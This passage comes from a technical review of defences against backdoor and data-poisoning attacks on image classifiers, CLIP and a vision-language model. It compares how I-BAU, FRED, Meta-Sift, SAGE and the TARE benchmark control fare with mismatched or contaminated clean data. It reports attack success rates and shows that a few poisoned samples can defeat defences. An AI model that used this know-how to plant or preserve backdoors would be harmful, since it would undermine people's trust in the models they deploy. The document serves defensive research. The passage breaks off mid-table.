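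Synthesised images can look realistic and still work poorly as clean data. Chen and colleagues tried a stronger generator that produced almost perfect road signs, but the average ASR after I-BAU was still more than ten times what it was with original images. They traced this to two differences in how the model responded to the synthesised images. Its predictions on them were easy to change with a small perturbation, so I-BAU's search found that perturbation instead of one resembling the trigger. The model also fitted these images less well than its training data, so unlearning changed the weights more and accuracy fell.

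FRED adds a condition for each problem. Its search favours images on which the model's prediction stays the same under the most harmful shared perturbation, and on which the loss barely changes when the weights change slightly. Against one attack on GTSRB, the two conditions together raised accuracy from 86.5% with GMI to 94.5% and lowered the ASR from 10.1% to 5.9%.

The second condition has a similar effect to GIC, because both supply the repair with images that the model already fits. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, using only this condition kept accuracy between 94% and 97% but left an ASR of at least 37%. Using only the first condition brought the ASR as low as 2%, but accuracy was at most 82%. The same trade-off between preserving the model and changing it appears in the GIC results, but it is much steeper here.

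FRED's synthesised images often worked as well as original images and sometimes better. They also combined well with a very small amount of real data. Against an input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, one real image per class gave 52% accuracy and an ASR of 18%. Adding 20 synthesised images per class raised accuracy to 85% and cut the ASR to 1%, slightly better than using 20 real images per class.

Chen and colleagues describe FRED as needing no in-distribution data, but its generator has to learn from a large collection of related images. They tested four collections on CIFAR-10 against one attack, and measured each collection's distance from CIFAR-10 by how much change it would take to turn one labelled dataset into the other. Tiny ImageNet was the most distant and gave the highest accuracy, 89%, with an ASR of 2%. Caltech-256 was slightly closer but left an ASR of 24%. They suggest this is because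 it has only 30,609 images, too few to train the generator well. This is weak evidence that a collection's size can matter more than its distance, since it comes from only four collections and one attack.

### Some methods lose the removal instead of the accuracy

The harm from outside images also depends on what the defence does with them. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with two trigger-reconstruction methods, Neural Cleanse and TABOR. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR after Neural Cleanse was 16% with original images and 70% with outside images. The two Trojan triggers still worked at least 97% of the time when the defence used outside images. TABOR's average rose from 18% to 75%. Accuracy fell by only 9 points with Neural Cleanse and 6 with TABOR.

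Wei and colleagues didn't test these methods, which come closest to supporting the claim that in-distribution data is essential for removal. A likely explanation is that many small patches can change the model's prediction on images it classifies with low confidence, which would hide the attacker's shortcut much as a shortage of images does.

By contrast, *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence designed for unlabelled outside images. The defence copies the suspect model and replaces some of the copy's weights with random ones, more in the deeper layers, to break the link between trigger and target. It then trains the copy to reproduce the suspect model's outputs on clean images. With 5,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 test images, the defence cut the attack success rate of BadNets from 99.93% to 3.00% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

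For their out-of-distribution tests, Pang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet and a set of 20,000 ImageNet pictures spread over 1,000 classes, most of which the suspect model had never learned. They report satisfactory results against most attacks. Like Chen and colleagues, they used the suspect model to label the images, but they kept its full list of probabilities instead of a single label. A picture of a monkey might get 40% for "dog" and 30% for "cat". The single label "dog" would be wrong, but the copy can learn something from the probabilities about how the original model classifies animals.

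### Models that can supply their own clean images

Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, offer another source. A backdoored one produces the attacker's picture when the noise contains a trigger and ordinary pictures otherwise, so a defender can run it without the trigger to get clean-looking data. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) tried this on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. Its repair removed the backdoor as well with generated images as with the same number of real ones, which was 10% of the training data. The quality of the repaired model's pictures also changed similarly in both cases. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024), another defence, likewise found no significant difference between using real and synthetic data.

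An and colleagues find the backdoor without clean images, by reconstructing its trigger using only random noise. They then train the model to ignore the trigger, using clean images to preserve picture quality. Fine-tuning on 10% real data without this training left the attack success rate close to 100%. They add that a defender can't generate clean images with a classifier, which outputs labels rather than pictures. FRED gets round this only by using a generator from elsewhere.

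### Three kinds of mismatch in a vision-language model

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests mismatched data on models that write text about images. In its main setting, the attacker fine-tunes the adapter, a small component that passes image features to the language model, so that the model outputs a fixed phrase whenever the image contains the trigger.

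The OrthoPurify defence is unusual in that it never trains the suspect model on the clean examples. Instead, the defender fine-tunes the original, public version of the adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples to estimate roughly how clean fine-tuning changes the weights. OrthoPurify then finds the ten main directions of the suspect adapter's weight changes, compares them with the ten main directions from clean fine-tuning, and removes any of the suspect adapter's directions that differ by an angle of more than 50°.

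In the mismatch test, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used a backdoored model trained to caption images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They replaced the clean COCO examples with other data and measured caption quality by CIDEr, where a higher score means closer agreement with captions written by people.

| Clean examples | What differs from the training data | CIDEr, BadNet | CIDEr, TrojVLM |
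|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 121.48 | 107.66 |
| COCO | Nothing | 125.85 | 130.08 |
| Flickr30k | Source of the photographs | 111.80 | 122.37 |
| Compact COCO | Captions of about 4 words instead of 10 | 112.03 | 121.21 |
| VQAv2 | Task: short answers to questions | 119.29 | 108.63 |

The ASR fell from at least 99% to 0% in all eight defended cases. The main tests use 512 images per setting, and if this one did too, the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%. Mismatched data did affect the captions. With BadNet, the caption score was 14 points lower using Flickr30k than using COCO. With TrojVLM, it was 21 points lower using VQAv2 than using COCO, although still slightly above the undefended model's score.

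Yang, Zhou and colleagues present the three replacements as levels of mismatch, but the damage doesn't follow that order. Data from a different task did the least harm with BadNet and the most with TrojVLM. Captions in a particular style also score higher on CIDEr, so some of the loss may reflect different wording rather than worse descriptions.

OrthoPurify probably tolerates mismatch because it needs the clean data only for a rough estimate of the directions that benign fine-tuning takes. If the estimate is poor, the method treats some harmless directions as suspicious and removes them, which lowers caption quality. This tolerance depends on having the public weights from before the attack, which the defender of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch doesn't have. The mismatch test covers only one model and two attacks, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why a few steps are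 enough assumes data from the same distribution.

### What "a different distribution" covers

The studies use similar terms for quite different changes, so their results can't simply be ranked from mild to severe.

| Study | Defender's data | What changes | Labels or captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Brightness-changed images | Lighting | Match the model's classes |
| Wei and colleagues | Synthetic images | Pictures come from a generator | Match the model's classes |
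| Wei and colleagues | ImageNet pictures | Source of the photographs | Match the model's classes |
| Chen and colleagues | Related datasets | Source, and often the classes | Supplied by the suspect model |
| Pang and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet and similar | Source and classes | None needed |
| Yang, Zhou and colleagues | Flickr30k, Compact COCO, VQAv2 | Source, caption length or task | Come with the dataset |

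Only a few of these tests change one thing at a time. The brightness test changes only the lighting, though it uses edited versions of existing pictures instead of new ones taken in different light. The ImageNet test changes the cameras, the framing and the typical appearance of each object all at once, so we can't tell which caused the 8-point average loss. None of these studies uses photographs of the same objects taken with another camera or from another angle.

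These experiments also don't deliberately vary the mix of classes, though a defender might easily collect many ships and few frogs. Chen and colleagues lost some classes in their tests as a side effect of the suspect model's labelling, but didn't measure the effect of this separately. *RPP* (2026) shows that existing defences get worse as classes become less balanced, but this result concerns the model's training data, not the defender's set.

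The effect of wrong labels on backdoor removal is also untested, except where the suspect model supplied the labels. Some evidence exists for detection, where the defender only has to decide whether a model has a backdoor. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), mislabelling 30% of a small clean set lowered a detector's accuracy from 96% to 90% on one attack and from 70% to 66% on another. Wrong labels could do more harm to a removal method that trains on them, because the model would learn the errors directly.

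These experiments also do not combine an unfamiliar source with a shortage of labelled images. Wei and colleagues always used a clean dataset 5% the size of the training set. Chen and colleagues varied the number of original and synthesised images but excluded outside images from that test because some classes had too few of them.

Every study also tests the repaired model on data like its original training data, so moving away from that data can only count as a loss. A real defender may care more about other images. Someone who repairs a road-sign classifier with pictures from their own vehicles' cameras might lose accuracy on GTSRB but gain it on the images those vehicles capture, and none of these experiments would measure that gain.

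## Experiments that put poisoned samples into the clean data

The images in the source experiments came from many places, but none contained the attacker's trigger. A defender who picks "clean" samples from the same untrusted source as the training data cannot be sure they are free of it. The defender might, for example, scrape a dataset from the internet or buy it from a vendor, then set part of it aside for the defence. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) gives the example of crowdsourced video, where collecting clean data would mean monitoring how people film and upload it.

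### The odds of a clean draw

If a share $p$ of a large pool is poisoned and the defender draws $n$ samples at random, the probability that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$.

| Poison in the pool | 20 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically zero |

If 1% of the data is poisoned, a random draw of 100 samples is entirely clean about 37% of the time. A draw of 1,000 contains ten poisoned samples on average and is entirely clean about once in 23,000 tries. When a defender draws 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random, each image has a 2% chance of selection. The training data can therefore contain at most two poisoned images for the defender to have at least a 95% chance of a clean set.

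A larger draw doesn't raise the expected share of poison, so these odds only matter if a few poisoned samples can ruin a defence.

### Five methods with a contaminated set

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put poisoned samples into the clean data used by five defence methods. One was I-BAU, which three of the researchers had also developed. The others were Neural Cleanse; MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored models from examples; MW-Net, which uses a trusted set to decide how much weight to give each training sample; and a detector that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies.

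| Method | Defender set | Bad samples in it | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 100 CIFAR-10 images | 1 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 1,000 MNIST images | 10 | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 GTSRB images | 30 | ASR | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 1,000 GTSRB images | 8 | ASR | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | 100 CIFAR-10 images | 20 | Test accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

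AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50%. The first four rows used the BadNets attack. The MW-Net test used wrong labels without a trigger.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues summarise these results as a dramatic deterioration in performance with less than 1% poison in the set, but only the I-BAU test used less than 1%. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at 1%, and Neural Cleanse was tested at 3%. MW-Net's trusted set was 20% mislabelled, the same rate as its training data, so it was about as bad as an unchecked random sample. Even so, MW-Net reached 81.84% accuracy, compared with 69.99% for training without a defence, and kept more than half of its benefit.

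MNTD trains 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones as examples. It may have failed because poisoned images in the defender set put a backdoor into the models that were supposed to be clean.

I-BAU looks more fragile than Neural Cleanse, since 8 poisoned images did more damage to it than 30 did to Neural Cleanse. Zeng, Pan and colleagues explain that both methods remove a backdoor by training the model on correctly labelled images with a reconstructed trigger. The poisoned images reinforce the backdoor because they pair the real trigger with the attacker's label. I-BAU adds its reconstructed trigger to fewer images, so the poisoned images outweigh these more easily.

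No experiment tested this explanation by varying the number of patched images. I-BAU's published objective adds the perturbation to every image in the set, so the explanation presumably refers to how they ran the method. However, the difference in sensitivity itself is well supported. In another test, they gave both methods 1,000 images drawn at random from the poisoned GTSRB training set. Over five attacks, the average ASR was 65% after Neural Cleanse and 96% after I-BAU, almost as high as with no defence.

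### One poisoned image among 20,000

The overall percentage of poisoned samples does not show whether they are concentrated in one class. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested contamination on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its defence finds the perturbations that most disturb the model's internal representation of each clean image, then trains the model to ignore them. The defender had 20,000 ImageNet images, 20 for each of 1,000 classes. The researchers added images that contained the trigger and carried the attacker's target label, so all the contamination fell in the target class.

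| Poisoned images added | Share of the target class | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.82% | 61.01% |
| 1 | 5% | 19.03% | 60.73% |
| 2 | 9% | 68.68% | 60.14% |
| 5 | 20% | 83.08% | 60.59% |
| 20 | 50% | 98.80% | 60.62% |

Two poisoned images, 0.01% of the set but 9% of the target class, were enough for the backdoor to work two-thirds of the time. Clean accuracy barely changed, so the defender would have had no warning. An unchecked sample would be much worse, because the attacker had poisoned 0.3% of the original training pairs and a random 20,000 from that pool would include about 60 poisoned pairs.

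When Wang and colleagues instead removed all 20 target-class images from the clean set, the ASR was 0.03% and accuracy fell by one point. A defender who knew the target class could therefore have avoided the problem with little loss of accuracy, but a real defender usually doesn't know which class that is. These results cover one attack on one model, with no repeats reported.

Some detectors are much less affected. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes one that uses a trusted reference set to flag suspicious inputs to a CIFAR-10 model. When 5% of that set carried the trigger for the model's backdoor, the AUCs of the detector's three versions fell from 0.968–0.997 to 0.878–0.931. Using a different attack's trigger in the 5% changed the AUC by at most 0.002.

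Not every detector tolerates poisoned samples in its clean data, though. *ASSET* (2023), which presents a detector for poisoned training data, reports that ten poisoned samples in a clean set of 1,000 made the detector ineffective.

Contamination with a different trigger did no harm, which suggests that contamination is mainly dangerous when the defender's data and the model's training data share a source. Someone who downloads a model and photographs their own test images is unlikely to include the attacker's trigger by accident.

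### Whether people can pick out clean images

A defender could inspect the samples before trusting them. To test how well this works, Zeng, Pan and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each with a different attack. Each person inspected one dataset, so each dataset had three inspectors. They viewed each image with its label on a web page and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

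| What the attack changes | Number of attacks | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86% |

People did well when the label was wrong because they could see that it didn't match the picture. A frog labelled "airplane" looks wrong even if its trigger is invisible. Image-only attacks, which include clean-label backdoors, leave the frog labelled "frog" and change the picture only slightly. An inspector who rejected a random 10% of images would miss 90% of the poison, so a miss rate of 86% is close to chance. Across the whole study, the inspectors rejected 9.1% of the clean images.

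Rejecting clean images costs little if the defender needs only a small set. The important figure is how much poison remains among the accepted images. If $m$ is the share of poisoned images that inspectors miss and $r$ is the share of clean images they reject, then

$$\text{contamination after inspection}=\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

In this study $p$ was 10%. For attacks that change both image and label, inspection reduces this to about 1.3%, or 13 poisoned images in a set of 1,000, which is still more than the eight that defeated I-BAU. For image-only attacks, inspection reduces $p$ only to about 9.5%.

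Inspection works much better against changed labels when the pool contains less poison. If 1% of the pool were poisoned, about 0.12% of the images accepted by the same inspectors would be poisoned. A set of 1,000 accepted images would then be entirely clean about 30% of the time, and a set of 100 about 89% of the time. Requiring several people to approve every image should help further, but the published results are averages over inspectors, so they don't show how often all three missed the same image.

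The study acknowledges that it used only CIFAR-10 and that people might notice more in larger pictures. But checking large datasets takes a lot of work. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) notes that validating just 1% of a 6,000-class version of ImageNet would mean inspecting more than 78,000 images.

### Why outlier detection often picks poison

Software could select the images instead. Zeng, Pan and colleagues adapted five methods that score how unusual each training image is, and kept the images with the lowest scores. They used each method to select 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 per class, and counted the clean ones in the target class.

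None of the selection methods was reliable. In the BadNets test, a third of the target class was poisoned, so a random selection would have been about 67% clean. The best method's selection was 76% clean, and two of the others did slightly worse than random. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack that poisoned 10% of the target class, one method selected only poisoned images.

That method uses the trained model to produce a typical image of each class, then keeps the training images closest to it. If the trigger had become the model's strongest evidence for the class, the typical image would contain something like the trigger, which would explain the failure.

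### How Meta-Sift selects a clean subset

Zeng, Pan and colleagues designed their own selection method, Meta-Sift, around a different test. A model trained only on clean images should make large errors on poisoned ones. It would call a patched frog a frog, while the poisoned label is "airplane". Meta-Sift therefore looks for a way to divide the dataset $D$ so that a model trained on one part, $B$, does as badly as possible on the rest:

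$$\max_B \sum_{z\in D\setminus B} L(\theta_B,z)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta_B=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)$$

This is a bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem contains another. To score a possible division, the defender must first train a model on $B$. A model trained on the poisoned part would also do badly on the clean part, so to distinguish the two, the formula requires $B$ to contain at least half of the dataset, on the assumption that most images are clean. $B$ must also contain the same number of images from each class.

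Trying every division of 50,000 images is impossible. Meta-Sift instead gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, using a small network that computes the weight from the classifier's loss on that image. The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on the whole dataset for one pass, with every image counting equally.
2. For each batch in a second pass, take a trial training step using the current weights. Adjust the weighting network to increase the loss on low-weight images, then train the classifier with the new weights.
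3. Repeat the first two steps with different random seeds, to get five pairs of classifier and weighting network.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur each image, and average the weights that the five pairs give it.
5. Keep the images with the highest average weights in each class.

The final algorithm doesn't enforce the rule that $B$ must contain at least half of the images. It starts with weights close to 1 and stops after one pass, which should leave most weights high. Support for the selection method therefore comes more from experiments than from an exact solution to the formula.

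### The claim of 100% precision

In the CIFAR-10 tests, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, in all three runs of each of the twelve attacks. It also selected no poisoned images with up to 40% poison, or against any attack tested on GTSRB, on a face dataset and on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. At 50% poison, the majority assumption no longer held, and Meta-Sift selected between a quarter and two-thirds as many poisoned images as random selection would.

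When an attack targets a single class, only that class contains poison, so only 100 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that Meta-Sift picks could be poisoned. Even if three runs were fully independent, finding no poison in the resulting 300 images would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a contamination rate above about 1% in that class. In the CLIP test, one poisoned image in a class of 21 was enough to cause harm. The consistent results across so many attacks are stronger evidence than any single result.

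After I-BAU, the average ASR over five attacks was 7% when the defence used images that Meta-Sift had selected from poisoned GTSRB data, compared with 11% when it used randomly chosen clean images. Zeng, Pan and colleagues suggest that images which keep high weights after cropping and blurring are unusually clear examples of their class, which may help the search for triggers.

The Meta-Sift paper also tests attackers who know how the method works and add noise to the poisoned images to make them look clean. The selected data stayed free of poison, but this is weak evidence for Narcissus because the noise cut that attack's own success rate from 100% to below 10%. BadNets is a better test because it still succeeded about 90% of the time with the noise added.

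Later results are less favourable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, studied defenders who start from a pre-trained network and can train only its last few layers. When they used Meta-Sift to select the cleanest 1% of each class, it failed against simple attacks, including BadNets. It did worst on SVHN, a noisy dataset of house numbers, when the same trigger was in both the pre-trained network and the training data.

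Zhang and colleagues also tested their own method, which keeps images that belong to the largest cluster of their class in every layer of the network and gives priority to those whose nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. It did much better than the other methods, selecting only clean images in 212 of 225 cases, but about one selection in 17 still contained poisoned images.

This test shows that the claim of 100% precision for Meta-Sift doesn't carry over to every setting. It doesn't contradict the original results, because the training setup was different and Meta-Sift was designed for networks trained from scratch. A defender can't tell from the selected images alone whether the claim holds in their own setting.

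### Using verified poison as well as verified clean data

Careful inspection can find poisoned examples as well as clean ones, and most defences throw the poisoned ones away. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses both. On CIFAR-10, its defender has the poisoned training set and only 22 verified images, of which 20 are clean (two from each of the ten classes) and two are poisoned.

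Twenty-two images are too few to train a classifier on, so SAGE compares images instead. The defender first trains a network on another dataset, CIFAR-100, so that similar images get similar internal representations. For each unverified training image $i$, SAGE then takes a weighted vote of the verified images:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how much extra weight the most similar images get in the vote. SAGE deletes image $i$ if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5, and the defender trains a new model on the remaining images.

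Han and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks. Three used no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. On CIFAR-10, these three succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while deleting less than 2% of the training set.

The results for the four backdoor attacks were weaker:

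| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with SAGE | Clean accuracy with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.0% |

Han and colleagues say that SAGE suppresses these attacks without discarding too much data, but a trigger that works 46% of the time is still a serious backdoor. The only defence in the comparison that did better on all three Wicked attacks left models with about 50% accuracy.

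The balance of the verified set across classes mattered more than its size. In tests on the attacks without triggers, SAGE wrongly deleted about 200 clean images when the verified clean images were spread evenly over the classes, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when they were chosen at random. A likely reason is that the verified poisoned images all come from one class. If that class has no verified clean image, its other clean images resemble the poisoned examples more than anything else in the set.

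Han and colleagues also used Meta-Sift in reverse, deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average, so many poisoned images can rank above the bottom 1,000. The test doesn't measure the purity of Meta-Sift's top 1,000, which is what the original claim is about. If the other 395 poisoned images were spread evenly through the remaining 49,000, every 1,000 images would include about eight.

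SAGE still depends on correct verification. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when one of the "clean" examples is poisoned, or when an attacker deliberately makes the poisoned images unlike one another. Finding two poisoned examples also takes more work than it might seem. With 1% poison, a defender who inspects random images would need about 200 inspections on average to find two, even with no mistakes.

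The labellers in the human study caught only about 14% of image-only poison, the kind SAGE targets. At that rate, a defender would need about 1,400 inspections to find two poisoned images and would wrongly reject about 130 clean ones. SAGE therefore needs the forensic expert it assumes, because ordinary inspectors would give it a set of "poisoned" examples that were nearly all clean.

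## Re-analyses of published benchmark results

Published benchmark tables can favour some defences over others even when every method gets the same clean images. This matters because a defender who has a clean, correctly labelled set from the right distribution still has to choose a defence, and these tables are the obvious guide. Recent studies have investigated the problem by re-running defences, often with controls that the original experiments lacked.

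### Settings chosen with the evaluation data

Most removal methods have a setting that controls how much they change the model, such as the number of neurons to prune or the number of rounds of unlearning. A larger change usually weakens the backdoor but lowers accuracy. Some experimenters choose this setting using the ASR, which a real defender would not know.

ANP, Wu and Wang's pruning method, uses a threshold to decide how many neurons to remove. According to *TARE*, BackdoorBench picks the threshold with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on the test set, as long as accuracy falls by no more than 10% of its original value. The published ASR is therefore the lowest that any permitted threshold could achieve, measured on the same images used to choose the threshold.

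To find out how much this matters, the researchers applied ANP to twins of the backdoored models, trained by the same recipe but without enough poison to create a backdoor. ANP lowered the accuracy of the BadNets twins by 2.49 percentage points with BackdoorBench's rule and by 6.44 points with a rule that doesn't use the ASR. For the WaNet twins, the losses were 1.78 and 6.79 points. The researchers had predicted in writing that the two rules would agree to within a point. A likely reason for the gap is that someone who can't see when the trigger stops working has to prune more to be safe.

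A rule that ignores the ASR can also prune too little. In a separate set of experiments, the researchers pruned as many neurons as they could without losing more than two points of accuracy on the defender's own images. This left an average ASR of 51% and cleared the backdoor (an ASR of 5% or less) from only 3 of 14 models. Pruning a fixed 20% of neurons instead cleared five of eight models, but it lowered accuracy by 7.67 points on average and destroyed two of the eight.

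Zeng and colleagues make a subtler kind of selection in I-BAU's CIFAR-10 results, which they report at the point where its accuracy has dropped to about the level of the most effective rival method. They measure accuracy on the 5,000 test images that the defender didn't receive and mention no separate validation set, so they apparently used the evaluation images to choose when to stop I-BAU. This probably biased the scores very little, since the standard error of an accuracy measured on 5,000 images is only about half a percentage point. The bigger problem is that identifying the most effective rival requires knowing the ASR.

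Matching two methods on accuracy is a reasonable way to compare them, because it stops one from looking better just by sacrificing more accuracy. But it doesn't give a defender a rule for when to stop. On GTSRB, Zeng and colleagues ran I-BAU for a fixed 100 rounds, which a defender could copy.

The number of rounds can make a large difference to the result. Against an attack that hides its trigger during poisoning, I-BAU left an ASR of 11.10% after 20 rounds and 0.23% after 90, while accuracy fell from 84.58% to 84.06%. A defender who could see only the accuracy would have no reason to run the extra 70 rounds. Zeng and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.1 in their main experiments but 0.0001 for a WaNet model they had downloaded, and they don't explain how a defender would know to use the smaller rate.

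### Why equal data is not neutral

Zeng and colleagues gave every method the same 5,000 clean images, so none had the advantage of more data. The comparison may still be unfair, because the methods use clean data for different purposes and one of them, DeepInspect, was designed to work without it.

Accuracy after DeepInspect fell by 11 points when Zeng and colleagues cut the clean set from 2,500 images to 100. DeepInspect normally generates its own images, so the number of clean images the defender has shouldn't affect its results. If the researchers gave it these smaller sets to work from, as they had with a set of 5,000, the decline came from how they ran the comparison.

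The original version of DeepInspect, which uses synthetic images instead of real ones, might have done worse overall, since such images were a poor substitute when Chen and colleagues gave them to I-BAU. Without a run of that version, nobody can tell whether the real images helped DeepInspect, or how it would perform for a defender who has no real images.

Fine-Pruning had to set aside some of its images (1,000, by one of the paper's two accounts) to decide how far to prune. I-BAU could use all 5,000 for the repair because it used the evaluation images to choose its stopping point on CIFAR-10. The two methods nominally had the same data, but I-BAU used twice as many images.

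Fine-Pruning left most backdoors intact with 5,000 clean images, and setting aside 1,000 of them to decide how far to prune is too small a loss to explain this. If only 100 images were available, the same split would leave 20 for that decision. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 20 images is about 9 points, nearly half of the 20% drop at which the method stops pruning. Methods avoid this problem if they need no such check or if they run it on images supplied by someone else.

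BackdoorBench compares methods whose inputs differ even more. Wu and colleagues built it to make comparisons fair and reproducible, and it tests 11,492 attack-defence pairs under a standard protocol. But CLP needs only the suspect model, fine-tuning also needs a clean subset, and ABL, which looks for poisoned samples and makes the model unlearn them, needs the whole poisoned training set. Changing the amount of clean data would not make a comparison of these three fair.

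A comparison could instead start from the defender's resources. If the defender has only a suspect model and 500 clean images, the comparison would include only methods that can run with these, and each method would have to use those same 500 images for repair, tuning and deciding when to stop.

### A control without a backdoor

Benchmarks report how much accuracy a poisoned model loses during repair. A model with no backdoor might lose just as much under the same defence, although readers often attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. *TARE* tests this by applying the same defence to a never-poisoned twin. The name refers to the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to get the weight of the contents.

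Each twin has the same network, training recipe and random seed as its poisoned counterpart. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the researchers poisoned ten of the 50,000 training images and kept a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. When they bypassed the restriction and poisoned no images, the measured performance drops changed by at most 0.35 points.

The next table shows the clean accuracy, in per cent, of the two models before and after the I-BAU defence, on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack. The figures are calculated from published averages over eleven training runs.

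| | Before I-BAU | After I-BAU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71 | 88.01 | 5.70 |
| Poisoned model | 91.65 | 87.80 | 3.85 |
| Difference | 2.06 | 0.21 | 1.85 |

A standard benchmark contains only the poisoned model's row, which shows a drop of 3.85 points. But the twin, which had no backdoor to remove, dropped by 5.70 points. Most or all of the poisoned model's drop could therefore come from what I-BAU does to any model.

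In general, let $Q$ be clean accuracy, $P$ the poisoned model, $T$ its twin and $D$ the defence. Then

$$\underbrace{Q(P)-Q(D(P))}_{\text{reported cost}}=\underbrace{Q(T)-Q(D(T))}_{\text{tare}}+\text{interaction}$$

The interaction is the drop the defence causes in a poisoned model minus the drop it causes in a clean one. For I-BAU it is 3.85 − 5.70 = −1.85 points (95% interval −3.93 to +0.23).

The 1.85-point gain cannot be attributed to removing the backdoor, because the poisoned model started 2.06 points lower and may have had less accuracy to lose. To check whether they could correct for the lower start, the researchers made never-poisoned models worse by giving some a few wrong labels and training others on less data. Both kinds started 0.38 points below their counterparts. The interaction was −0.28 for the models with wrong labels and +0.01 for those with less data. With larger starting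 gaps of a little over a point, it was −0.65 and +0.25, respectively.

The effect of a lower start therefore depends on what caused it, and nobody knows which kind of damage poisoning resembles more. So TARE reports the twin's loss next to the usual loss figure and doesn't subtract one from the other.

The researchers repeated the procedure for the eight defences in BackdoorBench's BadNets results, again on CIFAR-10. The table gives losses of clean accuracy in percentage points. Some of the reported losses can be calculated from the other published figures.

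| Defence | Reported cost (poisoned model) | Tare (never-poisoned twin) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 |

Under seven of the eight defences, the backdoor-free twin lost between 0.13 and 5.70 points. ABL severely damaged most of its twins, probably because it unlearns the samples it finds most suspicious, and in a clean dataset these are ordinary images. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if its detector finds a backdoor, but the detector raised a false alarm on 5 of the 11 twins, and the repair then lowered their scores by 2.71 points on average.

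The second column matters to anyone who downloads a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. SAU has a smaller reported loss than NAD, but if the chance of a backdoor is 10%, the expected loss is about 2.6 points with SAU and 0.5 with NAD, because the model is probably clean and SAU does more damage to clean models. The researchers found a few such reversals on BadNets, but none held up on WaNet or the Blended attack, so the example shows how to use the twin but doesn't establish that NAD is generally safer.

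The control also revealed a problem in BackdoorBench's training settings. For three of its 16 attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the learning rate is first due to drop at pass 100, but training ends after 100 passes, so it never does. The resulting models are undertrained, and fine-tuning them on clean data improves them whether or not they contain a backdoor. Averaged over fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD, the WaNet twins gained 1.84 points under the original schedule and lost 0.78 under a schedule that does reduce the rate. Swapping the schedules on BadNets turned a loss of 0.50 into a gain of 2.08. The researchers read 48 defence papers and found two whose claims that their defence didn't reduce accuracy depended on these undertrained models. The problem doesn't change how defences rank against a given attack, since they all start from the same poisoned model, but it undermines comparisons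 between attacks and any claim that a defence improved accuracy by removing a backdoor.

### Costs at different clean-data budgets

A twin also shows how the clean-data budget affects the reported cost when there is no backdoor to remove. *TARE* reports such a test on ten CIFAR-10 models trained without poisoned data. The researchers varied only the share of the training data that the defender received. They also ran the same defences on ten poisoned models to see whether the backdoor survived. In the table, the cost is the accuracy lost on the never-poisoned models, in percentage points.

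| Clean data | Cost of Fine-Pruning | Cost of fine-tuning | Backdoors that fine-tuning cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
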